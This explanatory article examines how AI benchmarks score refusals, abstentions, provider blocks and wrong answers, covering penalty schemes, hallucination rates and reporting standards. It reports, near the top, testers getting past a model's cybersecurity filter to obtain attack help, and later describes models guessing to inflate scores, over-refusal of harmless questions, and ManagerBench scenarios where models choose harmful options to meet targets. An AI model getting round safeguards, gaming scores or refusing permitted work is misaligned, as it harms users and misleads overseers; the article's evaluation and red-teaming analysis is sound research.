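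The British government's AI Security Institute tested ability and safeguards separately, on different versions of the model. Anthropic published both sets of findings in its June report. To measure ability, the institute let early versions of Mythos 5 attack simulated computer networks.

| Simulated network | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Company network with weak security | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts | Same result |
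| Similar network with basic defenses | Not solved; reached step 21 of 23 at best | Not solved; slightly more steps on average |
| Industrial control system | Not solved | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |

The institute concluded that Mythos 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them. It drew no strong conclusion from the failure on the industrial system. The simulated networks were easier than real ones because nobody was defending them, but the institute also thought the models would probably have done better with more tokens.

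The institute tested the safeguards by trying to get past the final version of Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Within a few hours, its testers got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and it warned against using these times to compare Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models.

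To test the filter rather than the model's ability, Anthropic chose attack tasks that older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete. If Fable 5 failed them, the safeguards were probably the cause, not a lack of skill. Anthropic also invited outsiders to try to defeat similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. By June 5 they had made about 100,000 attempts, and only two had succeeded, each on a single task. A private contest on Fable 5 itself had received 2,000 submissions, none successful. The tasks were easy enough for the underlying models, so these failures are evidence about the filter.

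## How should a test score "I don't know"?

An abstention is better evidence about a model's ability than a refusal, since a model abstains because it doesn't know the answer. Here are three made-up replies to the influenza question from the first section.

- "I don't know which of these enzymes copies the genome." This is an abstention.
- "I can't help with questions about how viruses replicate." This is a refusal on grounds of policy.
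- "I'm not able to answer this question." This could be either, because the model gives no reason. The stop code wouldn't settle it, since all three responses end normally.

Most benchmarks give refusals, badly formatted answers and "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. Scoring "I don't know" this way has the side effect of rewarding guessing.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

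A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, the guess earns 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. In general, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

If a test gives 0 for both an abstention and a wrong answer, guessing is never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response on such a test, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

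"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that giving no credit for "I don't know" keeps models hallucinating, because developers choose models and training methods partly by their benchmark scores. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks it reviews give no such credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an abstention may score lower than an answer judged fair despite factual errors.

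The same researchers later tested part of this argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They had four models answer each question twice, compare the answers and abstain if they disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

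The article also compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

The model o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt asked both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and moved ahead, by 21.8% to 20.2%. This suggests it had trailed because it abstained, not because it knew less. Its extra guesses raised its share of correct answers by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by about 56. Only about one in eleven of these guesses was right, so few users would have wanted them.

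### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is to make a wrong answer score less than an abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1−t), where t is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. To get the highest score, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds t and abstain when it is lower. The table shows how this rule applies to a model that is 60% sure of an answer.

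| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, and the 2026 article uses 3.)

Giving credit for abstentions works just as well. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, the confidence threshold for answering is still t.

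Exams for people have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics competitions, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE. An exam with five options per question can cancel the benefit of blind guessing by deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.2. A student who can rule out even one option still gains on average by guessing.

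### SimpleQA

SimpleQA was an early attempt to count abstentions separately. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 questions, each with one indisputable answer. A second model graded every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. People checked 300 of these grades and disagreed with two.

One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, and so does a suggestion that the user look it up online. A response counts as incorrect if it names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk probably scored too, even with a caveat that this is uncertain.

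The last column of the table below subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | −14.5 |

GPT-4o scores 9 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on accuracy, but 15 points lower when each wrong answer subtracts a point. With that penalty, it also scores lower than Claude 3 Haiku, which got one question in twenty right. Someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one should prefer Haiku to GPT-4o on these questions, even though GPT-4o can clearly answer more of them correctly.

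Wei and colleagues combined the results into an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. With C correct answers, N questions and A attempts, this works out as

$$F = \frac{2C}{N + A}$$

If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, attempting it adds 2p on average to the F-score's numerator and 1 to its denominator, which raises the score F whenever p is above F/2. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so it would gain from any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right. The threshold is lower for weaker models, so they gain from less likely guesses. Wei and colleagues pointed out that the F-score encourages guessing and suggested a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative.

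### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, adopted a fixed penalty of 1. Their test for Artificial Analysis had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt asks for just the answer and adds that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A grading model sorts the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. With C correct and W wrong answers to N questions, the main score is

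$$100 \times \frac{C - W}{N}$$

Partial answers and abstentions score 0. The penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes the confidence threshold t one half, so answering raises the expected score when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 4.8, although its accuracy was 36% and GPT-5 and Grok 4 each reached 39%. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

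In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 questions. It dropped questions that had become too easy, so scores are not comparable with the old ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the model got about 12% of the questions wrong. The remaining 9% or so were partial answers and questions not attempted.

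The test also has a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. Jackson and colleagues define it as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{N - C}$$

For Fable 5.2 this is about 12/21, or 57%, but it could be anywhere from 51% to 63% because the published figures are rounded. It does not mean that 57% of the model's answers are wrong.

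The website Live in the Future makes a mistake of this kind with GPT-5.5. It divides a hallucination rate of 86% by an accuracy of 57% and concludes that the model gives 1.51 wrong answers for every correct one. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right. The model gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions, or about 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one.

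Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates in version 1.1, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8%. Its name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters, so it may not know much, and it probably gets its low rate by abstaining on most questions it can't answer.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers matters even at the top of the ranking. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon scored at most 64. Given Carbon's hallucination rate, its accuracy was at most about 66%. With a penalty of 9 and the same responses, Fable 5.2 would score about −29, and Carbon would beat it unless Carbon's accuracy was below roughly 15%. Fable 5.2 is the better choice if one wrong answer in eight is acceptable; otherwise, Carbon is.

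### When knowing more lowers the score

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index uses two measures from AA-Omniscience instead of the test's main score. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model that answered no questions would have a hallucination rate of zero, so it would get the full 5 points, a third of the 15 the test can contribute.

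This formula can also penalize a model for learning something. Suppose that out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets 79 right and 12 wrong and abstains on 9. If it then learns the answer to one of those 9, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 12/21 to 12/20, because the denominator includes abstentions. The higher accuracy adds 0.10 points to the index and the higher hallucination rate subtracts 0.14. The net loss is only 0.04 points, but the index should not fall when a model gives one more correct answer and no more wrong ones.

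### What happens to blocked questions

A rule that scores abstentions above wrong answers does the same for refusals if the grader puts both in the same class. In the grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues published, "not attempted" covers refusals, empty responses and admissions that the model doesn't know the answer. A SimpleQA grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) likewise has one class for refusals, admissions of ignorance and answers too vague to make a claim. A response blocked by the provider should therefore score 0 on AA-Omniscience, the same as "I don't know".

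Suppose a model would get 40% of the questions right and 60% wrong, but a filter blocks a random half of the questions.

| | No filter | Half blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 20% |
| Wrong | 60% | 30% |
| Blocked | 0% | 50% |
| Score | −20 | −10 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 37.5% |

The filter improves the score by 10 points, although the model itself has not changed. If a filter blocks a share b of the questions at random, it multiplies the score by 1 − b, which moves it towards zero. This raises negative scores, which the large majority of models had at launch, and lowers positive ones. If a filter blocked half of Fable 5.2's questions and there were no fallback, its score would fall from 67 to about 34.

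Its hallucination rate would nevertheless drop from 57% to about 10%, because out of 100 questions it would get 39.5 right and only 6 wrong. The rate alone therefore can't show whether a low score comes from an honest model or a strict filter.

Real filters block questions by subject, so a filter that happened to block the subjects where a model is usually wrong would raise the model's score even if it was already positive.

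Artificial Analysis says that a proprietary model may score lower when every available service blocks a question, but that the effect is not material. On this test, a block can also raise the main score if the model would otherwise have answered wrongly.

The Fable models are a special case, because Artificial Analysis lists them with a fallback on this test too. A blocked question can then earn +1 or −1, depending on the fallback model's answer. Compared with leaving these questions blank, the fallback raises the main score only if it gets more of them right than wrong.

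### Tuning to the threshold

A common objection to penalties is that developers can raise a model's score by changing how readily it answers. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions and a 20% chance on each of another 60. If it answers all 100, it gets 48 right and 52 wrong on average, and scores −4 if each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one. If its developer trains it to abstain on the 60 hard questions, it averages 36 right and 4 wrong and scores 32, so it gains 36 points without learning any new facts. On a test without penalties, the same change would lower its accuracy from 48% to 36%.

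This is partly what a penalty should do, since most people would rather not receive 48 wrong answers to get 12 right ones. But the best threshold depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues contrast made-up meanings for an acronym, which do little harm, with false statements about an elevator's weight limit. A model tuned to a threshold of one half would state that limit when it was 51% sure.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point. That would lower the threshold to one third, but the same threshold would still apply to every use.

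### How models read an instruction to abstain

The AA-Omniscience prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. As a result, one model may answer when its confidence is 50%, and another only when its confidence reaches 90%. Their scores then differ even if they have learned the same facts.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in every question, which they call an open rubric. Their 2026 article shows how much difference this can make. The table gives average scores per question on SimpleQA with a penalty of 1.

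| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Gemini stays first, but the order of the other three reverses. The gaps between those three are small when the rule is not stated, and the researchers ran each model with its default settings, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, Grok 4's gain of 0.20 suggests that it had answered many questions even when it could detect that it was probably wrong.

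The open rubric also made comparing two answers more useful, as the method now improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested. With no penalty, the models used the comparison to pick the better answer instead of abstaining, so accuracy also rose slightly.

Stating the scoring rule helps only as far as a model can judge its chances of being right. In all but one case, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when they answered without the comparison method, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. These tests therefore measure both what a model knows and how well it judges its own knowledge, and a low score can come from weakness in either.

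Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model that abstains when it should if the prompt states the penalty for wrong answers may still guess with confidence in ordinary conversation, so a test that doesn't state its scoring rule may better predict how the model will answer users.

Three classes are also too few for answers that express doubt. In one example from the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, the question is who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The model says it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, and the response counts as not attempted. If the model had written "probably Alvin Goldman", the grader would presumably have marked it wrong and deducted a point, although the model expresses doubt in both replies.

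## Should a refusal count as an error, and what should the results table show?

An evaluator can decide how to score "I don't know" by choosing how heavily to penalize wrong answers. Refusals are harder to score because people disagree about whether a refusal is a failure. Most benchmarks give it a zero, which can be fair or absurd depending on the question.

### Reasons to count a refusal as an error

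When a model returns a stop code instead of an answer, the result is for most purposes about as useful to the user as a wrong answer, although it doesn't mislead anyone. If a score is meant to measure how often a system will do the job for a hospital or a software company, it should count refused tasks as failures.

A fixed denominator also keeps models comparable with each other and with people. Xun and colleagues compare models with the official pass marks of Japan's licensing exams, which are close to 60% in most of the 11 health professions. Suppose a model answers 70% of an exam and gets 80% of those answers right. It earns 56% of the marks and falls short of a 60% pass mark, as a person who left the same questions blank would. If the evaluator dropped the blanks, the model would score 80% and pass.

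Dropping refusals would also let a model raise its score by declining hard questions. A model that gets 90% of the easy half of a test right and 30% of the hard half scores 60% overall. If it declines the whole hard half, its accuracy on answered questions rises to 90%, while its strict accuracy falls to 45%. A filter that happens to block the most difficult subject has the same effect.

### Reasons not to count it

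People read benchmark scores as measures of ability, but a zero for a refusal doesn't measure ability, so a model's score can be far out of line with what it can do. For example, Claude Fable 5 ranked 94th on a science test, even though at least 89% of the answers it gave were right.

The zero given for a refusal also depends on a filter that the provider can update overnight without changing the model. A paper published six months after testing may report a refusal rate that customers no longer see. A wrong answer from a fixed version of a model doesn't go out of date in this way.

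The last objection concerns incentives. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and one adds a filter that stops nearly all dangerous requests but also blocks 5% of harmless ones. On an exam of only harmless questions, the filter lowers that company's score by up to 5 points, and the company gets no credit for stopping dangerous requests. If customers choose models by their scores on such exams, the company has a reason to weaken the filter.

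### Three refused requests

How much each of these reasons matters depends on what the system refused. It might refuse to multiply 17 by 23, to explain what the enzyme reverse transcriptase does, or to help make a flu virus spread more easily between people.

All the reasons to count a refusal as an error apply to the multiplication question. The user needed 391 and didn't get it. A filter that blocks arithmetic protects nobody, so counting the refusal doesn't unfairly penalize a safeguard. If the provider fixes the filter the next day, the score is still correct for the day of the test. Kelly and colleagues likewise count refusals as failures because their tasks are basic and harmless. The objection about ability still applies, though, because a refusal doesn't show that the model can't multiply.

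The enzyme question is hard to score. A student who asks it gets nothing from a refusal, and dropping it would tilt the test towards other subjects. But if the refusal counts as an error, a reader may well conclude from a low biology score that the model doesn't know biology, and Anthropic largely removed this kind of block two months after Fable 5's launch. The block may also come from a filter that stops real attempts to build weapons, and the exam measures the filter's drawback but not this benefit. That is a good reason to measure the benefit in another test, but a poor reason to leave out the drawback, because the student gets no answer either way, and a developer who can hide the drawback has less reason to make the filter more precise.

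Most of this reasoning reverses for the flu request, because the refusal is meant to leave the user without an answer. A fixed denominator is still useful, but the refusal now counts as a success in the numerator. Dropping refusals would be misleading, since a system that refused 99 of 100 such requests and helped with the last would look as if it helped every time. The objection about changing filters still holds and is more worrying here, because a good safety score can overstate the system's safety as soon as the provider loosens the filter. If someone puts such a request into an ordinary knowledge test, the charge that the test punishes safeguards is true.

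The right score therefore depends on both the request and the purpose of the test:

| Refused request | Test of usefulness | Test of ability | Test of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 23 | Error | Missing | Error |
| What reverse transcriptase does | Error | Missing | Error, for blocking too much |
| Making flu spread more easily | Leave it out | Missing, so test without safeguards | Success |

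Before they see any results, evaluators should decide which requests a model ought to answer. If they decide afterwards, they can excuse the refusals of a model they like. They face a similar decision with badly formatted answers, where the right mark depends on whether the format is part of the task.

### JMed48k checks whether the models knew

Xun and colleagues' benchmark, JMed48k, marks as wrong any refusal, unreadable answer, service error or question with no surviving result. They argue that a licensing exam measures whether answers are correct, not how well a candidate chooses when to abstain. This is persuasive for refusals and abstentions. It is much weaker for service errors, such as a timeout on the provider's computers, because an exam board would presumably let candidates resit a paper interrupted by a power cut.

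Xun and colleagues also tested the reason for some of the zeros in their results. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini often abstained on picture questions after the researchers had removed the pictures. The researchers sent 746 of these questions again and told the models to make their best guess even if they couldn't see the figure. If the models had known the answers but been overcautious, they should have done well this time. GPT-5 got 25.0% right and GPT-5 mini 24.5%, compared with about 20% expected from random guessing.

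The researchers conclude that the models really didn't know, which seems mostly right. Each result is about two standard errors above 20%, so the question text may have helped a little. But when GPT-5 mini answered picture questions without the picture, it was right about 62% of the time. Its abstentions were clearly not a random sample of the test, so dropping them would have greatly overstated what it could do without pictures.

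According to the paper, these percentages cover only the responses with a readable answer, 250 from GPT-5 and 475 from GPT-5 mini. But no whole number of correct answers out of 250 rounds to 25.0%, and none out of 475 rounds to 24.5%. The percentages do fit 65 correct out of all 260 questions and 119 out of all 486, so the unreadable guesses were probably counted as wrong. Counting them as wrong changes the results by at most one percentage point, but readers wouldn't have to work this out if the paper had printed the number of correct answers.

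The experiment was mainly meant to measure how much pictures help, by subtracting a model's accuracy without pictures from its accuracy with them. The result depends heavily on how abstentions are scored.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained without the picture | 11.2% | 20.3% |
| Gain from pictures, abstentions scored wrong | 22.9 points | 23.1 points |
| Gain, abstentions dropped | 17.0 points | 12.2 points |
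| Gain, abstentions scored at the forced-guess rate | 20.1 points | 18.1 points |

The last row credits each abstention with the share of correct answers in the forced-guess test, which was 24.5%. Without pictures, GPT-5 mini scored 49.2% and abstained on 20.3% of questions, so its adjusted score is 49.2 + 20.3 × 0.245 = 54.2%. With pictures it scored 72.3%, a gain of 18.1 points over the adjusted score.

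Xun and colleagues use the first rule in their main results and call it the most conservative. It is conservative for an accuracy score, because a zero can only lower the score. But the gain from pictures is a difference between two scores, and zeros in the run without pictures lower the score that is subtracted, which makes the gain look larger. Dropping the abstentions makes the gain look too small, because it removes the questions on which the picture mattered most. The forced-guess figure is the best of the three because it replaces an assumption about the missing answers with a measurement.

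The zero rule can push a model's score below chance. On questions whose answer options are themselves pictures, blind guessing would earn 20.4%. Without the pictures, GPT-5 mini scored 8.1% and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 6.5%, largely because both often replied that they couldn't see the options. That may be acceptable for a nursing exam, but as a description of the models, it gives less credit for correctly saying that a picture is missing than for guessing at random.

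A forced-guess test works for abstentions because the model can guess when told to. It is little help with a provider block, since the filter will usually stop the second request too.

### ManagerBench treats indecision as failure

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts language models in the position of a manager with a target to meet. In 1,428 scenarios, one option meets the target but exposes people to some harm, and the other protects them but misses the target. For example, a harvesting system can finish before a storm if it reduces the safety zones around farm workers. In another 1,012 scenarios, only cheap furniture is at risk, and the benchmark counts meeting the target as correct. This second set identifies models that avoid any option that mentions harm.

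Simhi and colleagues require the model to write "My answer is" and then A or B, and they score any response without a clear choice as incorrect. They argue that a safe option was always available and that inaction is itself a failure. This is reasonable in management, where leaving a decision unmade also has consequences. But a real manager could also suggest a third option or ask a superior, and the researchers acknowledge that their format rules out alternatives.

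The rule hardly matters for seven of the eight model settings, because fewer than 5% of responses lacked a choice. The exception was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning limited to 128 tokens, which made no choice in 44.51% of cases, compared with 0.20% when its reasoning was unlimited. The published percentages are precise enough to convert back into counts over all 2,440 scenarios.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning limited | Reasoning unlimited |
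|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 980 | 1,656 |
| Wrong choices | 374 | 779 |
| No choice | 1,086 | 5 |
| Correct, out of all scenarios | 40.2% | 67.9% |
| Correct, out of choices made | 72.4% | 68.0% |

Simhi and colleagues report that unlimited reasoning improved the model's results on both sets of scenarios, and suggest that deeper reasoning may help with ethical dilemmas. But the extra reasoning may mainly have helped the model make a choice at all, since the limited version was right slightly more often than the unlimited one when it did choose. The limited version may have answered only the easier scenarios, though, so the paper is right to advise caution with its results.

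The main safety score is also easy to misread, because a low score doesn't mean that the model chose the harmful option in all the other scenarios. The limited version chose the safe option in 34.3% of the 1,428 scenarios that put people at risk. It chose the harmful option in at most about 26% of them, since it made only 374 wrong choices in the whole benchmark. The unlimited version had a much higher safety score, 56.0%, but chose the harmful option in about 44% of these scenarios.

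The 1,086 missing choices may not have been refusals. A search of the limited version's responses for phrases such as "cannot choose" found none, though it would have missed refusals worded differently. The researchers attribute the missing choices to the limit on reasoning, but truncation could also explain them. The researchers appear to have capped this version's responses at 1,024 tokens, and in a published example the model discusses both options at length before choosing in the last line. If the cap cut off many responses, the argument that inaction is a failure doesn't apply to them, because the model hadn't yet reached a decision.

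### A results table that lets readers choose the rule

No single rule for counting refusals suits every purpose, so a good results table gives readers the information they need to apply their own rule. The table below gives this information for the invented systems A and B, which took the same test of 200 questions. It splits A's 30 refusals by source and adds the test conditions, which are also invented.

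| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes** | | |
| Correct answers | 144 | 158 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 40 |
| Provider blocks | 27 | 0 |
| Refusals written by the model | 3 | 0 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 0 |
| Malformed answers | 10 | 2 |
| Truncations | 0 | 0 |
| Service errors after retries | 0 | 0 |
| **Scores** | | |
| Strict accuracy | 72.0% | 79.0% |
| Coverage | 80.0% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 90.0% | 79.8% |
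| Accuracy on common support (160 questions) | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| Bounds | 72–92% | 79–80% |
| Composite score | 84.0% | No fallback |
| **Conditions** | | |
| Retries | Up to 3, service errors only | Up to 3, service errors only |
| Fallback | System C, after refusals only | None |
| Access | Provider's API, default filters | Open weights, run locally, no filter |
| Test dates | November 3–4, 2026 | November 5, 2026 |

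The counts matter most because readers can use them to apply scoring rules the evaluator didn't consider. Someone who wants to drop refusals but still count malformed answers as wrong can divide A's 144 correct answers by the 170 questions it didn't refuse to get 84.7%, compared with 79.0% for B. Subtracting the wrong answers from the correct ones gives A 64% and B 59%.

A leaderboard without room for all these rows can still show coverage next to strict accuracy, so that readers can work out accuracy on answered questions and the upper bound. Publishing a second score, as Vals AI does for models with a fallback, also lets readers choose which score to use.

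Readers can't calculate two of the scores from these counts. Accuracy on common support depends on which questions each system answered, and the composite score depends on how many of the 30 questions refused by System A were answered correctly by System C. The evaluator should therefore publish a file with one line for each system's response to each question, giving the outcome, the stop code and, where a fallback answered, its name and whether it was right. The file can identify questions by number, so the evaluator can publish it even when the questions are secret.

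The results table should also count outcomes separately for each test. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a text pattern failed to extract an answer from 0.1% of Llama 3 8B's responses on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and from 25.2% on GPQA, a graduate-level test. The average failure rate over six multiple-choice tests, about 8%, hides this difference.

A one-sentence definition of each outcome also helps. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), which asks models to judge a donor as good or bad, reports one figure per model for all unreadable answers, then uses examples to find out whether the cause was bad formatting or a refusal. In the example from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model writes that it can't judge the donor from such limited information. The paper attributes this to ethical guidelines, but the answer reads at least as much like an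 abstention as a refusal. With a clear definition, other researchers could check which column it belongs in.

The test conditions explain why a second evaluator might get different counts. Simhi and colleagues give the dates of their tests, August 7 to September 15, 2025, and the exact versions of several models. Xun and colleagues recorded a retry policy for each model in their run data. If one model gets five attempts after a blank response and another gets one, part of the gap in coverage comes from the evaluator's retry policy.

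*JudgeSense* recommends one more entry, the score of a system that does nothing useful. While that benchmark was being built, a flaw was found in the order of its test items that would have made a judge that always gives the same answer appear to have strong preferences. A similar check for refusals is to add an imaginary system that refuses every question. In the table above, its strict accuracy would be 0%, its accuracy on answered questions undefined and its bounds 0–100%. If this system outscores real ones on a benchmark, the scoring rule should be reviewed.

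Kelly and colleagues come close to this ideal table. For each of their 18 models, they publish the main score, its upper bound, and the shares of wrong answers, provider blocks, truncations and harness errors. Readers can use these to work out accuracy on answered questions, which the paper doesn't emphasize. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 2,976 correct and 233 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts, so its accuracy on answered questions was 92.7%, compared with a strict accuracy of 91.2%.

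### What reporting standards ask for

Several organizations published guidance on reporting in 2025 and 2026, but it is voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft about automated tests of language models. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, wrote a best-practice document for outside evaluators who run existing tests. The document mostly covers capability tests, where mistaking a refusal for inability does the most damage.

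*What information should AI evaluators share?* by Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to state what a test is for and to document its metrics, datasets and procedures. An evaluator who followed this guidance would have to explain how refusals affect the score, because the rule for scoring refusals is part of the metric and the right rule depends on the test's purpose.

The 2025 STREAM standard is a checklist for the reports that AI developers publish about their models. Its first version covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge, where filters block many requests and a score of zero can make a model look safe. Experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies contributed to the standard.

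EvalEval's Evaluation Cards project gathers published results into a common format. Anyone with a source can report a wrong or missing number, and the project keeps a history of corrections. Such a history would suit scores that change when a provider changes its filter, as long as each score is dated.

There is little evidence about how many evaluators follow such advice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) uses STREAM to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were chosen because their documentation was among the most detailed. The comparison therefore can't show what is normal, especially not for academic benchmark papers. Nobody seems to have counted how many of those papers report refusals separately. A small team could do this in a few days by checking a hundred recent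 papers for a refusal count, a coverage figure and a test date.
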